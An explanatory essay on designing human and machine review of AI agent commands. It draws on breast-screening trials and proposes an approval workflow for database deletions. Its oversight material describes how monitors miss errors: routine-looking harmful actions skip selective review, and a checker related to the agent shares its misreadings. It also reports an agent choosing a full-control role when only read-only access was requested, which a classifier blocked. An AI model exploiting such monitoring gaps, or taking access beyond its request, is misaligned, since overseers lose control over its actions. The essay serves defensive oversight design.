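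In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent mistakenly chose a role that would have given full control of the whole account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

Selecting which commands a person checks saves time and makes errors more common among them. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 commands are harmful, and software passes 200 commands to the programmer, including nine of the harmful ones. About one in 22 of the commands she checks is harmful, instead of one in 1,000. At five minutes each, she needs about 17 hours to check the 200, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000. If she catches 80% of the harmful commands she sees, she stops about seven of the ten.

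That last figure holds only if she uses the time she has gained. In Yan's simulated day of errands, people who decided on 10 actions instead of 18 were no stricter with the bad ones. Fewer prompts give people time to check carefully, but the design also needs something that gets them to do so.

Selective review fails when a harmful action looks routine, because the reviewer never sees it, as happened with the tenth command in the example. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier doesn't remove all risk and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The best randomised evidence on selective review comes from breast screening, where software has decided which scans get a second reader.

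### Letting a machine replace one checker

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it raised the rate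 by less than 20%. It met that standard, but the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 would probably have been found at a later screening, if at all. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper takes as a sign that finding them early did some good.

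It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings and found that reading with AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as double reading (a ratio of 1.01). The saving in labour is therefore better established than the gain in detection. The EDITH trial will test the saving on nearly 700,000 women in the UK over three years. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says the aim is to find out whether most scans need only one specialist.

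People can also discard what a machine checker finds. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past scans from 50,000 women in London and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google system's. Many of the researchers work for Google. Pairs of specialists then settled the disputed cases. At one of the two centres, they settled every case that either reader wanted to follow up. The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. The number of ordinary readings halved, but the number of cases that needed a joint decision rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40% if a joint decision takes five times as long as one reading.

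Before the joint decisions, at least one of the first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterwards. The specialists overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Some of these decisions were reasonable. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the AI had not marked the right place, so the specialists were looking at healthy tissue. They also correctly dismissed many false alarms. A machine checker is more useful if it can show people where the problem is, which for a deletion means naming the records that should not be on the list.

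An agent and the machine that checks it may be versions of the same model, or models trained on much the same text. They may then miss the same errors, as two engineers with the same training might. For example, if the agent takes "old accounts" to mean accounts that nobody has used since January, a related checker may read the phrase the same way and approve the command. This weakness matters less in radiology, because the radiologist and the software learned to read scans in very different ways and so have some chance of missing different cancers.

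Nobody seems to have measured how strong this dependence is for agents at work, and tests with planted errors can easily miss it. In Anthropic's study, the researchers supplied the dangerous commands, so the 89% measures how well the classifier recognises danger in someone else's command. It may not apply to mistakes the agent makes because it misread a request. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 errors are slips and 20 are misreadings. A checker that catches 90% of the slips but shares every misreading would stop 72 of the 100 errors, while a test with planted slips would put its catch rate at 90%.

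A checker from another company may help, but giving the checker different information probably helps more. The checker can read the original request and query the database itself, without seeing the agent's account of what the command does. An ordinary program with a fixed rule, such as "hold any deletion of more than 100 records", can't misread the request because its rule doesn't depend on the request.

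### Redesigning the approval of the deletion

The programmer's agent issues about a hundred commands a day, and she is now asked to click "Approve" for each one. Her firm could begin by limiting prompts to commands that change live data, send something outside the firm or spend money. A small program would identify these by looking up which database the command connects to, instead of relying on the agent's description. This might leave two prompts a day.

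For each of these, the screen first shows her only the original clean-up ticket and asks which database the command should touch and roughly how many records it should affect. She types "test, 40". The software runs a count on the database and shows the result, "live, 1,140", beside her answer. Because the two don't match, the command stays on hold until she has looked at a sample of the records.

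This check works even when the programmer answers from habit. If she has typed "test, 40" every day for a month and types it again without thinking, her answer still conflicts with the count. She also can't copy the count from the screen, because it appears only after she answers.

A model from another company then gets the ticket, the count and the sample, but not the agent's explanation. Its assessment appears after she has made a provisional choice, and if the model flags a problem, the command stays on hold. Once a week, the software shows her a test prompt that runs nothing and contains a planted error. The error varies between a wrong database, a missing backup and records that don't belong on the list. A team of ten produces about 40 results a month, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 15 percentage points.

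The design leaves out the question about the agent's assumptions because the evidence for it is too uncertain. It also doesn't include a second engineer in routine cases, but the programmer should call one if she wants to go ahead despite a mismatch.

| What the programmer does | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reads the ticket and types her expectation | 30 seconds |
| Compares it with the database's count | 15 seconds |
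| Looks at ten of the records and the date of the last backup | 2 minutes |
| Reads the second model's opinion and decides | 15 seconds |
| **Total for each command** | **3 minutes** |

Checking ten real prompts and one planted prompt a week would take her 33 minutes. If she now checks 500 prompts a week at eight seconds each, the time Yan's participants spent on each decision, she spends 67 minutes and probably catches much less. These times are guesses, and sorting out a mismatch could easily take another ten minutes. The firm also has to pay someone to write the lookups and the planted errors.

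Nobody has tested this combination, and the separate benefits may not add up, just as two questions were no better than one for Ghosh's participants. The programmers may also dislike it. The firm should judge it by how many planted errors the programmers catch, and track how often they approve a command despite a mismatch, since routine approval would mean they are clicking through the hold without checking.

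Some errors would still get through. If the program that sorts the commands misclassifies the live database as a test copy, she never sees a prompt. If the ticket itself names the wrong accounts, her expectation, the count and the second model's assessment may all agree. She also can't learn about the colleague's audit from the screen, so the firm could add a line to the ticket for listing who else uses the accounts, and have someone fill it in before the agent starts work.
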